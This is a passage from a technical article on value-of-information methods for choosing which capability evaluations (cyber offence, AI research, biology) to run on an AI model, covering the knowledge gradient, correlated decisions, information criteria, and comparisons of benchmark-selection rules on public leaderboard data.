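A single test has a predictive shift of 0.32, so biology would move ahead only if the result were more than three standard deviations above expectation. Two tests are worth about twenty times as much as one. As tests are added, the value of testing rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens as the evaluator approaches certainty, which would be worth 0.083. If the noise were 1, returns would diminish from the start, with the first test worth 0.025 and the second adding 0.018.

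Economists have known since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that the value of information can have this shape. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why. When finitely many actions are worth considering, each is best over a whole region of beliefs. If the current belief is well inside a region, a little information doesn't move it across the border, so the decision stays the same. With normally distributed beliefs, an extreme result is always possible, so the value of the first test is tiny rather than zero.

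Frazier and Powell's 2010 remedy works well here. It scores a test by the highest average value per repetition that any number of repetitions would give. The average peaks at 0.0028 with nine repetitions, about forty times the one-step value. The evaluator can also get much of the benefit by counting a whole set of tasks as one test.

*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that when many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them than to divide the tests equally. Suppose there are 100 independent options, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a noise variance of 16, and a budget of 100 tests fixed in advance. Testing each option once leads to a final choice with an expected value of only 0.61, because the option with the highest score got there mostly by luck. Testing ten randomly chosen options ten times each raises the expected value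 to 0.95, even though the evaluator learns nothing about the other 90.

Repetition does not help when the missing piece is a different test. Keep cyber at exactly 0, and let the biology estimate be −0.5 with a variance of 1. Suppose the biology test gives the model a new set of software tools, and nobody knows how much the tools raise or lower scores. The evaluator's belief about the tools' effect has a mean of 0 and a variance of 24, and is independent of biology capability. There are two tests, each with a noise of 0.5:

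- Running the biology tasks with the tools measures capability plus the effect of the tools. On its own it is worth 0.0004, because the tools' effect swamps the capability.
- Running calibration tasks measures only the effect of the tools. On its own it is worth exactly 0, since the tools' effect has no bearing on which area to protect.

Together the tests are worth 0.10, because the calibration score lets the evaluator subtract the tools' effect from the biology score. A knowledge-gradient policy would never start with the calibration tasks, and it would run the biology tasks only if every other test were worth less than 0.0004. If it did run them and the score came out as expected, the value of the calibration tasks would jump from zero to about 0.09, because the biology score makes the beliefs about capability and tools correlated. Looking only one step ahead therefore misses the value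 of starting the pair. The 2010 remedy doesn't help, because repeating either test on its own is still almost useless. An evaluator who suspects such a pair has to list it as a single combined test.

The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case either, since it assumes that each test measures one of the options. Even where it applies, it guarantees only that the policy will eventually choose a useful test, which may be long after the developer has decided.

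### Later variants

The line-sorting algorithm needs a finite list of options, but many engineering problems have settings that vary continuously. Powell lists a 2011 extension to continuous settings by Warren Scott, Frazier and himself. BoTorch, a later open-source package that Meta maintains, replaces the exact average over Z with an average over sampled values and optimizes that. According to the retrospective in INFORMS Journal on Computing, this made the knowledge gradient simpler to use, though still more complex than most alternatives.

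Other variants are for learning on the job, as when a hospital treats patients while finding out which treatment is best. Each trial then has an immediate payoff and also provides information. Ilya Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted the method in 2012 by scoring each option as its current estimate plus the product of its knowledge gradient and the number of trials left. The information term dominates early on, and near the end the policy mostly picks the option with the highest current estimate. Evaluations before a release are closer to the original problem, because a test result has no payoff apart from its effect on the decision.

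The retrospective singles out problems where information comes from sources other than direct measurement, such as a simulation that is easy to run but biased. Expected improvement has trouble with these problems because it scores an option by that option's own chance of beating the current best, whereas the knowledge gradient can score any observation whose effects on the estimates are known. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik describe dividing computing effort among several language models as a new problem of this kind.

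All of these still look for one best option. Ding et al. (2021) let the best option depend on covariates, which are known features of the case at hand, as the best drug may depend on a patient's age. The policy then chooses both an option and a kind of case to test it on, and measures a result's value by how much it improves the choices across all the cases that may come up.

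## How the decision determines what correlation is worth

A developer with staff for only one set of safeguards has to ask where the model is most capable. In most decisions about AI risks, however, each capability has its own threshold and safeguards, and the developer can add safeguards for cyber offence, biology, both or neither. The same tests, with the same correlations, can have very different values in these two kinds of decision.

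### A separate decision for each question

Let cᵢ be the level of capability at which the safeguards for question i have zero net benefit. Assume that the net benefit of adding them is wᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ), which is positive above this threshold and negative below it. The loss from a wrong decision is then linear in the model's distance from the threshold. A developer loses wᵢ per unit of distance by leaving out safeguards above the threshold or by adding them below it.

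With linear losses, the expected benefit depends only on the best estimate. The developer adds the safeguards if μᵢ is above cᵢ, and the expected benefit of this choice is wᵢ max(0, μᵢ − cᵢ). A test of question x will change the estimate to μᵢ + σ̃ᵢ(x)Z. If we draw the decision as a graph, as for picking the best option, it has just two lines: a flat one at zero for no safeguards and a sloping one for safeguards. They cross once, and the expected gain is wᵢ|σ̃ᵢ(x)| f(−|μᵢ − cᵢ| / |σ̃ᵢ(x)|), where f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z) as before. Since the developer can make each decision without regard to the others, the value of the test is the sum of these gains:

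KG(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ |σ̃ᵢ(x)| f(−|μᵢ − cᵢ| / |σ̃ᵢ(x)|)

A question with a predictive shift of zero adds nothing to the sum. One random number Z moves all the estimates, so the gains on different questions are correlated, but the average total gain is still the sum of the average gains. The formula uses only the size of each predictive shift, not its sign, so a high cyber score that lowered the AI research estimate would be just as useful as one that raised it by the same amount.

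### The three risk questions again

With all three thresholds at 0 and all three weights at 1, the formula gives these values for a first test:

| Test | Gain on cyber decision | Gain on AI research decision | Gain on biology decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 0.282 | 0.226 | 0 | 0.508 |
| AI research | 0.226 | 0.282 | 0 | 0.508 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

An evaluator who counted only what each test shows about its own question would start with the biology test, which is worth 0.368 against 0.282 for the cyber test. Counting what the tests show about other questions as well raises the cyber test to 0.508 at a correlation of 0.8, which puts it first, tied with the AI research test. The cyber test is worth 0.282 × (1 + correlation), so it overtakes the biology test once the correlation exceeds about 0.30. If mistakes about biology are weighted at least 1.4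 times as heavily as the others, the biology test comes first again even at a correlation of 0.8.

Say the evaluator runs the cyber test and gets a score of +1. The estimates rise to 0.5 for cyber and 0.4 for AI research, and the developer would now add both sets of safeguards. Another test in either area is useful only if it could reverse one of those decisions. A second cyber test is worth 0.039 and an AI research test 0.074. The biology test is still worth 0.368, so the evaluator should run it next.

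When the developer could protect only one area, a cyber score of +1 made a second cyber test more valuable because it brought cyber close to the leading option. Here the same score moves the cyber and AI research estimates away from their thresholds, which makes both decisions easier. Biology is the best area to test second whatever the cyber score is. The cyber and AI research tests are most valuable after a score of exactly 0, which leaves both estimates at their thresholds, but even then they are worth only 0.293 and 0.332.

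### Oil fields, mines and correlated projects

The formula comes from work on natural resources, where nearby sites tend to resemble each other. *The Value of Information in Spatial Decision Making* (Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji, 2006; journal version 2010) studies decisions about where to drill wells or set up wildlife reserves. The simple version of the formula assumes that the decision maker chooses all the sites at once, can choose any number of them, and gets a total value equal to the sum of the sites' values. The sites in the paper have a few discrete states, such as oil sand or shale, so Bhattacharjya et al. estimate the value of a survey by simulation.

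*The value of information in portfolio problems with dependent projects* (2012; journal version 2013), by the same authors, gives an exact formula for normal beliefs. The formula extends a much older result about a single go-or-no-go decision with linear losses. It also covers surveys of several projects at once, and for a survey of one project it is the sum above.

One of their examples has 100 projects, each with an expected profit of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A survey measures a project's profit with an error whose standard deviation is 1.5. If the projects are independent, the formula gives a value of about 64 for surveying all of them and only 3 for surveying five. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, surveying all of them is worth about 73 and surveying five is worth 66. Correlation therefore adds little value when the decision maker can test everything, but a great deal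 when most questions will go untested.

Eidsvik, Martinelli and Bhattacharjya used the formula to choose tests one after another in *Sequential information gathering schemes for spatial risk and decision analysis applications*. A mining company has to decide whether to reinforce the rock with bolts at each of 52 places in a tunnel. Bolting costs 30 units. The cost of leaving the rock unbolted rises with the number of joints, or cracks, in it, and has an expected value of 35 units and a standard deviation of 10. Without more information, the company would bolt everywhere. It can drill up to 30 boreholes and count the joints in each, which also gives information about the rock nearby.

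The table shows how the value of testing depends on the correlation length, the distance at which the correlation between two places falls to 0.05. The last column is for a policy that looks one test ahead and stops when no borehole is worth its price. The values in that column are net of the price of every borehole after the first.

| Correlation length | Value of the best single borehole | Value with further boreholes, chosen one at a time |
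|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 225 m | 3.6 | 17.0 |
| 300 m | 5.1 | 25.3 |
| 30 km | 81 | 94 |

With a correlation length of 125 m, the results from the best borehole are worth less than the 1.5 units it costs to drill and analyse, so the company should not drill it for those results alone. With a length of 30 km, the same borehole provides most of the value of perfect knowledge of all 52 places, which is 103 units. Choosing further tests one at a time helps most between these extremes, where a borehole informs many decisions but leaves some doubt about them.

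Eidsvik and colleagues also tried two policies that fix the order of the boreholes in advance and use the results only to decide when to stop. At 300 m, ranking the boreholes by their individual values gave 8.0 units, because the best ones are close together and provide much of the same information. An order that allowed for this overlap gave 18.6. The one-step policy, which could change the order in response to results, gave 25.3. In these simulations the assumed correlations were exactly right, which an evaluator of AI models can't count on.

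### Settled decisions

Spillover has little value when the decision it informs is nearly settled. If the AI research estimate starts at −2 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged, a cyber test still reduces the uncertainty about AI research as much as before. But the result would have to be more than 3.5 standard deviations above expectation to bring the AI research estimate up to its threshold, and the probability of that is about 1 in 5,000. The value of the spillover therefore falls from 0.226 to 0.00003. The cyber test's total falls to 0.282, and biology ranks first again.

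The cyber test keeps its lead over the biology test only if the AI research estimate is within about 0.38 of its threshold. A high correlation therefore justifies a test only if the developer could still decide the other question either way.

Testing a question can be worthwhile even when its own decision is settled. When the AI research estimate is −2, an AI research test is worth 0.226, almost all of it because the result informs the cyber decision. A direct cyber test is worth more, but the AI research test would be the better choice if its tasks were much cheaper to run.

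Eidsvik and colleagues give an example where the spillover from a test narrowly fails to change a decision. A company can store carbon dioxide in either of two underground reservoirs, each with a 10% chance of leaking. Storing gas in the second reservoir costs 1 unit plus a fine of 17 if it leaks, while not storing it costs 2 units in tax, so storage is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 5.9%. A good seismic result for the first reservoir lowers the second's chance of leaking to 6.1%, and a bad result raises it to 28%. The company avoids the second reservoir in both cases, so testing the first reservoir alone has no value for that decision, even though it changes the probability substantially.

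### The sign of the correlation

With separate thresholds, positive and negative correlations are equally useful, but this is not true of other decisions. The next table leaves out biology and shows the value of a cyber test for three decisions about cyber and AI research. Both means are again 0 and both variances 1.

| Decision | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
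| A separate threshold for each question | 0.508 | 0.282 | 0.508 |
| Picking the larger of the two | 0.056 | 0.282 | 0.508 |
| One decision on their sum | 0.508 | 0.282 | 0.056 |

The cyber test has a predictive shift of 0.71 for cyber and, depending on the correlation, 0.57, 0 or −0.57 for AI research. In the first row, the developer can act on each estimate separately, so the test's value depends on the sum of the absolute values of the two shifts.

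The second row shows the earlier problem of protecting only one area, with biology left out. Only the difference between the two estimates matters, and with a positive correlation it shifts by 0.14. A negative correlation moves the estimates in opposite directions and makes the test nine times as valuable.

The third row applies if the developer can take only one measure, such as delaying the release, and the harms from the two capabilities add up. The sum of the estimates shifts by 1.27 when the correlation is positive. When it is negative, good news about cyber is mostly offset by bad news about AI research, so the test is worth very little.

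A limit on the number of safeguards gives a case between the first two rows. Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji (2006) consider a conservation agency that can set up reserves on a grid of nine sites. Each site has a 50% chance of containing an endangered species, and a survey of all nine sites is right about each one 90% of the time. When the agency could set up any number of reserves, the survey became more valuable as neighbouring sites became more alike. When it could set up at most five, the survey generally became less valuable, because it then helps mainly by showing which sites are better than others.

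The limit could also make the survey more valuable. Suppose a successful reserve brings in five times its cost and the sites are unrelated. An agency with no limit would plan to use all nine sites, so the survey would help it only by ruling out sites that look empty, where a reserve would lose half its cost on average. An agency that can afford only five reserves also learns where to put them, which raises the survey's value from 2.25 to about 7 times the cost of a reserve. If the survey were right only 70% of the time, an agency with no limit would choose all nine sites whatever the survey showed, so it would gain nothing from the survey. Similarly, a developer who would add every safeguard anyway gains nothing from testing until it has too few staff to add them all.

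### Losses that are not linear

Under linear losses, a wrong decision about a model just over the threshold does almost no harm. Some stricter rules count any model over the threshold as a failure. If every wrong decision has a loss of 1, however close the model is to the threshold, the value of a test is the increase in the probability of deciding correctly. For an estimate that starts at its threshold, this increase is arcsin(|σ̃ᵢ(x)|/σᵢ)/π, where σᵢ is the prior standard deviation. A cyber test then raises the probability by 0.25 for the cyber decision and 0.19 for the AI research decision, while a biology test raises it by 0.28 for the biology decision. As with linear losses, cyber comes first if the evaluator counts the spillover, and biology comes first otherwise.

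Machine-learning researchers study this kind of problem as level set estimation, the task of finding where an unknown function is above a threshold. Some of their methods ignore spillover when choosing a test. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) takes the common approach of testing the point that is hardest to classify. The three risk questions tie under that rule, since each has a 50% chance of being over its threshold.

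*Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) compares local rules, which count a result's effect only at the tested point, with global rules, which count its effect everywhere. The local rules often chose points at the edges of the domain, where uncertainty is high but a result reveals little about the rest of the function. The global rules chose points in the interior, along the most uncertain part of the threshold. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) also uses a one-step look-ahead rule, but chooses points to enlarge the region known to be above the threshold. That objective would reward an evaluator for confirming a danger but not for ruling one out.

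Harm can also grow faster than capability. Suppose the harm is e^θ, where θ is the capability, and the developer's belief about θ is normal with mean μ and variance v. The expected harm is then e^(μ + v/2). With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this is 1.65, compared with 1 if the developer knew the capability was 0. Uncertainty alone can therefore justify safeguards, and the estimated capability at which they become justified rises as testing reduces the variance.

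Evangelou and Eidsvik (2017), in *The Value of Information for Correlated GLMs*, worked out approximate formulas for losses of this kind and applied them to a mine much like the one above. They compared several ways of sampling the rock:

| Sampling plan | Number of samples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All boreholes | 1,615 | $216,000 |
| Half of the boreholes, every second sample | 383 | $159,000 |
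| A quarter of the boreholes, every sample | 383 | $96,000 |

The same number of samples was worth about two-thirds more when the company spread them over twice as many boreholes. Neighbouring samples from one borehole are highly correlated and inform the same few decisions. This gives an evaluator a reason to prefer a few tasks in each of several areas to a long series of similar tasks in one area, provided that starting on a new area isn't too expensive.

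### Risk aversion

So far the developer has cared only about averages. A risk-averse developer would accept a somewhat worse average to avoid a very bad outcome, and this makes the decisions depend on one another. Under exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion, a normally distributed payoff is worth its mean minus a penalty equal to its variance divided by twice the developer's risk tolerance.

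Suppose leaving out the cyber safeguards and leaving out the AI research safeguards each have an expected payoff of 0.5 with a variance of 1, and the developer's risk tolerance is 1.5. Leaving out one set is then worth 0.5 − 1/3, or 0.17. If the two capabilities are independent, leaving out both is worth 0.33, so the developer does it. If their correlation is 0.8, the total has a variance of 3.6 and leaving out both is worth −0.2, so the developer would accept one of the risks but not both. A cyber result can therefore change the AI research decision without changing the AI research estimate, an effect the sum formula leaves out.

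Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, show when each team in an organisation can calculate the value of its own tests. If the whole organisation has the same linear or exponential utility and a department's payoffs are independent of everyone else's, the most the department should pay for information is also the most the organisation should pay. Correlated risk questions don't meet the independence condition, which is a serious problem for a risk-averse developer with separate cyber and AI research teams.

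Abbas and Hazen also warn against comparing departments by their gains in expected utility. In their example, one department chooses between nothing and a gamble with even odds of winning or losing $1,000. Another chooses between a certain $1,000 and a gamble that pays $2,000 with 90% probability and otherwise loses $2,000. If both have a risk tolerance of $3,000, knowing the outcome in advance is worth $459 to the first department and $623 to the second. But the gain in expected utility is larger for the first (0.142 against 0.123), so headquarters would buy the less valuable information if it compared those gains.

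Two test plans with the same average value can also differ in how likely they are to help. Evangelou and Eidsvik compare an exact test of one project with noisy tests of two correlated projects, setting the noise so that both plans have the same average value. With a correlation of 0.5, the exact test has a 50% chance of bringing no gain, compared with about 37% for the two noisy tests. A cautious evaluator might therefore prefer the noisy tests.

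### A single release decision

Sometimes the developer has only one decision to make, which is whether to release the model, and crossing any one threshold makes the release a mistake. The value of a test then depends on the probability that all the capabilities are below their thresholds together. In general no simple formula gives this value, but an evaluator can estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw a value of Z and calculate the new estimates that it implies.
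2. Draw many sets of true capabilities from the updated belief, and count how often all of them are below their thresholds.
3. Record the expected payoff of releasing or holding back, whichever is higher.
4. Repeat for many values of Z, average the recorded payoffs, and subtract the payoff of the best decision without the test.

Suppose the release decision depends only on cyber and AI research capabilities, both estimated to be at their thresholds. A safe release gains 1 unit, an unsafe one loses 1, and holding back gains nothing, so the developer releases if the probability that both capabilities are below their thresholds is more than 50%. With a correlation of 0.8, this probability is 40% before testing, and a low cyber score can raise it above 50%, so the cyber test is worth about 0.14 units.

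With no correlation, the same test is worth zero. However good the cyber score is, AI research still has a 50% chance of being over its threshold, so the developer never releases. A negative correlation doesn't help either, because a better cyber score raises the probability that AI research is over its threshold. When one failure is enough to block a release, a positive correlation is useful because one good result can be evidence that several capabilities are under their thresholds.

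Engineers who inspect bridges and offshore platforms have a similar problem, since the failure of one part may or may not bring down the structure. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) links the value of inspecting a part to how much the inspection reduces the probability that the whole structure fails. It prioritizes parts by how likely each is to fail and how much its failure alone would endanger the structure. It also notes that inspecting the parts most likely to fail reveals more about the condition of the others. If a single capability over its threshold would make a release unacceptable, each capability is like a part whose failure alone would bring down the structure, so an evaluator using this approach would start with the capability most likely to be over its threshold.

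With the biology question added, each of the three capabilities has a 50% chance of being over its threshold, and the probability that all three are below is only 20%. A perfect biology result could raise that probability to 40% at most, and a cyber or AI research result could never raise it above 50%. No single test can change the decision, so the knowledge gradient is zero for all three. Good results on all three tests could still clear the model for release, so the evaluator again has to value several tests together.

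## Choosing tests by information, by prediction or by decision value

The evaluator had to know each threshold and how serious each mistake would be to calculate what a test was worth. Often nobody has settled these yet, or several organisations will use the same results for different decisions. Statisticians have long chosen experiments by criteria that need neither. In *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs*, part of a textbook on surrogate models, Robert Gramacy describes the two most popular aims, which are to learn as much as possible and to make predictions as accurate as possible on average. For correlated risk questions, these aims can lead to different choices of test, and either choice can differ from the knowledge gradient's.

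### Information about all the questions together

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. A normal belief about one quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ log(2πev) nats. The information gain of a test is how much we expect it to reduce the entropy of the belief.

Information gain is symmetric. A score reduces uncertainty about the capabilities by exactly as much as knowing the capabilities would reduce uncertainty about the score. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use this fact to avoid calculations with complicated beliefs, and it also gives a short formula here. Before a test of question x, the score has a variance of λ + Σₓₓ. If the evaluator knew all the capabilities, only the measurement noise λ would remain. The gain is therefore

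½ log(λ + Σₓₓ) − ½ log λ = ½ log(1 + Σₓₓ/λ).

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) gives the information gained from several tests as ½ log det(I + K/λ), where K is the covariance matrix of the tested questions and I is the identity matrix.

 For a single test it reduces to the formula above.

The biology test comes first, with an information gain of ½ log 2.44, or 0.446 nats, compared with ½ log 2, or 0.347 nats, for the cyber test. The formula contains no covariance, so the ranking would be the same whether the correlation between cyber and AI research was 0 or 0.99. A cyber score does give information about AI research, but only through what it shows about cyber offence. Someone who already knew the model's true cyber capability would learn nothing about AI research from the score.

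Correlation starts to matter with the second test, when it can only reduce the information gained from a test. Once the evaluator has run the cyber test, the gain from an AI research test falls from 0.347 to 0.259, while the gain from a biology test stays at 0.446. An evaluator who maximizes joint information will avoid tests that repeat one another, but will never choose a test because it informs many questions.

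This criterion has diminishing returns, since earlier tests never increase the gain from a later one. Choosing the most informative test at each step therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. Malings and Pozzi point out in *Submodularity issues in value-of-information-based sensor placement* that the value of information lacks this diminishing-returns property. The 63% bound applies only to information, so it does not limit the losses from bad decisions.

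### Information about chosen questions

The evaluator can instead count only the information about particular questions. For each question, this is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new one. The cyber test lowers the variance of AI research from 1 to 0.68, a gain of 0.193 nats, so spillover now counts. The gains summed over questions are 0.539 for the cyber test and 0.446 for the biology test, which reverses their order. The cyber test's total exceeds its joint gain of 0.347 because the same evidence counts once for every question it informs. This repeated counting makes sense if each question has its own safeguards.

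Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make a similar change when choosing training data. Their criterion averages the information about predictions over the cases the user cares about. In their extreme example, someone wants to predict an unknown function for inputs between 0 and 1, and the function's values at distant points are almost independent. If they measure it at M, 2M and so on up to M², the total information grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the function between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

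In one of their experiments, a model trained on the cases with the most total information became less accurate as the pool of available cases grew, because a larger pool contained more unusual cases. An evaluator could make the same mistake by choosing a test of an obscure skill. If nobody knows how good the model is at that skill, the test offers a lot of information, whether or not the skill matters.

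However, counting only chosen questions removes the guarantee. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) gives a case with three normal variables in which one measurement reveals nothing about the target by itself but becomes useful after another. The calibration tasks in the earlier example with new software tools are another such case, so this criterion would miss them, as the knowledge gradient did. Their joint information gain is large, 1.95 nats, because the tools' effect is so uncertain, but it would be just as large if no other test used the tools.

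In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay showed that three different choices of what to learn about lead to three different criteria for selecting data. He suggested that their main weakness might be that they all assume the model is correct.

### Variance reduction

An evaluator who mainly wants accurate estimates can rank tests by the total variance each removes across the questions, Σᵢ σ̃ᵢ(x)². The cyber test removes 0.5 from cyber offence and 0.32 from AI research, for a total of 0.82. The biology test removes 0.85, so it ranks first by a small margin.

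When all the estimates are at their thresholds, the decision value is 0.399 times the sum of the absolute predictive shifts. Variance reduction squares the shifts, which favours one large shift over two moderate ones. The cyber test overtakes the biology test at a correlation of about 0.84 under variance reduction, compared with 0.30 under decision value for the three separate decisions.

Variance reduction also depends on the units. The biology test does well partly because the biology question has a prior variance of 1.44, while the others have a prior variance of 1. If we instead count the share of each question's variance that a test removes, the biology test scores only 0.59.

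| Criterion | Cyber test | Biology test | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint information gain | 0.347 | 0.446 | Biology |
| Information about each question, added up | 0.539 | 0.446 | Cyber |
| Variance removed, added up | 0.82 | 0.85 | Biology |
| Share of variance removed, added up | 0.82 | 0.59 | Cyber |
| Value for choosing one area to protect | 0.282 | 0.368 | Biology |
| Value for three separate decisions | 0.508 | 0.368 | Cyber |

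Only the last two rows depend on the current estimates. The information and variance rows would not change even if the AI research decision were almost settled.

These criteria are closely related. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022) replaces entropy with the expected loss from the best decision available, and measures a test by how much it reduces that loss. If the decision is to pick one option, the result is exactly the knowledge gradient. If the task is to estimate the answer to each question, with a squared-error penalty, the result is summed variance reduction. If the task is to state a probability distribution over all the capabilities, which few developers have to do, and the penalty for giving the truth a low probability is logarithmic, the result is joint information gain.

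### Predicting the benchmarks nobody runs

Smola compared criteria of this kind on real scores, in a setting where a developer can run a new model on only a few benchmarks and wants to predict its scores on the rest. He collected eleven tables of public results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. He randomly divided the models in each table into ten groups and held out one group at a time. He did this for five different divisions, which gave 50 splits per table.

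In each split, the means and correlations came from the other nine groups. Each selection rule chose its benchmarks, and the formula for updating a normal belief then predicted the held-out models' remaining scores. Smola measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in those scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the training models' average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

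The four main rules add one benchmark at a time to maximize one of these quantities:

- Entropy is the joint uncertainty of the selected scores. After the first pick, this rule always adds the benchmark that the earlier picks predict worst.
- Mutual information is how much the selected scores reveal about the scores on all the other benchmarks.
- Explained variance is the share of each benchmark's variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains, added up over all benchmarks. It matches the fourth row of the table above, except that it assumes no measurement noise.
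- Facility location finds each benchmark's best proxy, meaning the selected benchmark most correlated with it, and adds up those correlations, with negative ones counted as zero. The name comes from the problem of placing a few facilities so that every customer is close to one.

Under facility location, the cyber test scores 1 for the cyber question and 0.8 for the AI research question, a total of 1.8, while the biology test scores only 1. Once the cyber test has been chosen, the AI research test would add 0.2 and the biology test would add 1, so the biology test comes next.

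Smola calls both explained variance and facility location coverage objectives. If the estimated correlations were exact, explained variance would determine the expected R². Facility location does not account for what several proxies can explain together, but it needs only pairwise correlations (except to break ties) and has the 63% guarantee. Smola took facility location from *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), in which Yao and colleagues also use the text of benchmark questions to estimate how similar the benchmarks are. That could help with new tests that have no scores yet, although tests with similar wording can measure unrelated abilities.

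The next table shows the average R² with five benchmarks on the four main sets of scores. MMLU is a knowledge test with 57 subjects, MTEB tests models that turn text into vectors, MERGED pools nine leaderboards, and BenchPress collects scores from papers and developers' reports.

| Scores | Models × benchmarks | Share filled in | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random choice |
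|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| MERGED | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

On MMLU, even five random subjects do well, because a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences between models. Facility location chose the same five subjects in all 50 splits. Two of them, professional psychology and a miscellaneous category, were the best proxies for 48 of the other subjects. The other three it chose were all in mathematics.

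The eleven tables contain 32 comparisons, with three, five or ten benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of them and never significantly worse, and the counts against entropy were the same. Explained variance significantly beat facility location in six comparisons, but by at most 0.005. Some of the tables overlap and Smola did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the 15 significant results for facility location are not 15 independent confirmations.

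The first version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when only a few benchmarks were selected. But all benchmarks have the same entropy score at the first selection, and rounding errors had broken the tie. When Smola broke it by explained variance instead, mutual information's advantage disappeared.

### Why mutual information picks poor predictors

Choosing tests by mutual information starts with the benchmark that all the others together predict best, but that benchmark may be a poor predictor of the others. For example, if a benchmark's score is the average of ten unrelated tests plus a little noise, the ten tests together predict it almost perfectly, but it explains only about 10% of the variance of each one.

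This happened in the MERGED scores. Selection by mutual information usually started with the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explained 95% of the variance in that score, but the score alone predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of only 0.17. Selection by explained variance usually started with the astronomy section of MMLU, which alone predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of 0.53.

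Part of the problem is that information gain depends on the proportional change in variance. Halving a variance from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as halving one from 1 to 0.5, although the second change reduces expected squared error by fifty times as much.

Entropy has a different fault, which is that it selects benchmarks unrelated to all the others because they are hard to predict, even though their scores don't help predict any other benchmark. Entropy can also select contaminated benchmarks, whose questions have leaked into training data. Smola simulated a leak by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark by a fifth of the scale. On MTEB, entropy then put that benchmark among its first five picks in 90% of the trials. The coverage objectives never did so on any of the three tables he tried.

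Mutual information had done much better with physical sensors. Krause and colleagues tested it on temperatures from 46 sensors in a laboratory and on rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. It beat entropy in almost all cases, because choosing by entropy tended to place sensors along the borders, where part of their range was wasted. It also usually beat classical designs, including one that minimizes summed variance. However, Krause and colleagues found the classical designs by rounding an approximate solution, so better ones may have existed. It probably also matters that a temperature sensor whose readings can be predicted well from its neighbours' usually predicts theirs well in return, which need not be true of a benchmark that averages many skills.

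### When there are too few scores

BenchPress includes recent models from the leading developers, but about two-thirds of the scores are missing. For the five benchmarks selected by explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756. The actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than predicting the average score for every model. On MMLU, the implied R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920.

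Smola attributes about a fifth of the BenchPress shortfall to held-out models that had no scores on some of the selected benchmarks. Most of the rest came from bad estimates of the correlations. No selection rule did significantly better than random choice. A simpler way of estimating the correlations raised the R² for explained variance to 0.30, but it also raised the R² for random choice to 0.23.

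The number of models also matters. When Smola trained on only a tenth of the MERGED models, the R² for facility location fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as for random choice. The same cut hardly affected the results for MMLU, where a tenth still left more than 500 models with complete scores. The MMLU scores come from a leaderboard that closed in 2024, so the best data are for older models.

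The knowledge gradient would have the same problem, because it uses the same covariances to calculate predictive shifts. A sensible check is to hide some known scores, as Smola did, and see whether the predictions are as accurate as the correlations imply.

### Later models and limited budgets

Evaluators need to predict the scores of models that do not yet exist when they choose the tests. Smola therefore also selected five benchmarks using only older models and predicted the scores of newer models. HELM Lite is a general set of language-model benchmarks, and Epoch is a collection of results from the research organisation Epoch AI.

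| Scores | Older models | Newer models | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.382 |
| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.647 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, from January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.655 |
| Epoch, from July 2024 | 83 | 194 | 0.882 | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.588 |
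| Epoch, from January 2026 | 194 | 83 | 0.441 | 0.719 | 0.359 | 0.410 |

Facility location did well in the first three rows, but on Epoch the best rule changed with the date. The high R² values can also mislead, because the newer Epoch models score far above the older ones, and detecting that they are better overall raises a rule's R². When Smola instead measured errors against the newer models' own average, with January 2025 as the dividing date, facility location's R² was −0.96 and no rule's was above zero. On HELM Lite, the same adjustment lowered facility location's R² from 0.72 to 0.37. A few benchmarks may therefore show that a new model is stronger in general but give little idea of where it is unusually strong, which a risk evaluator often needs to know.

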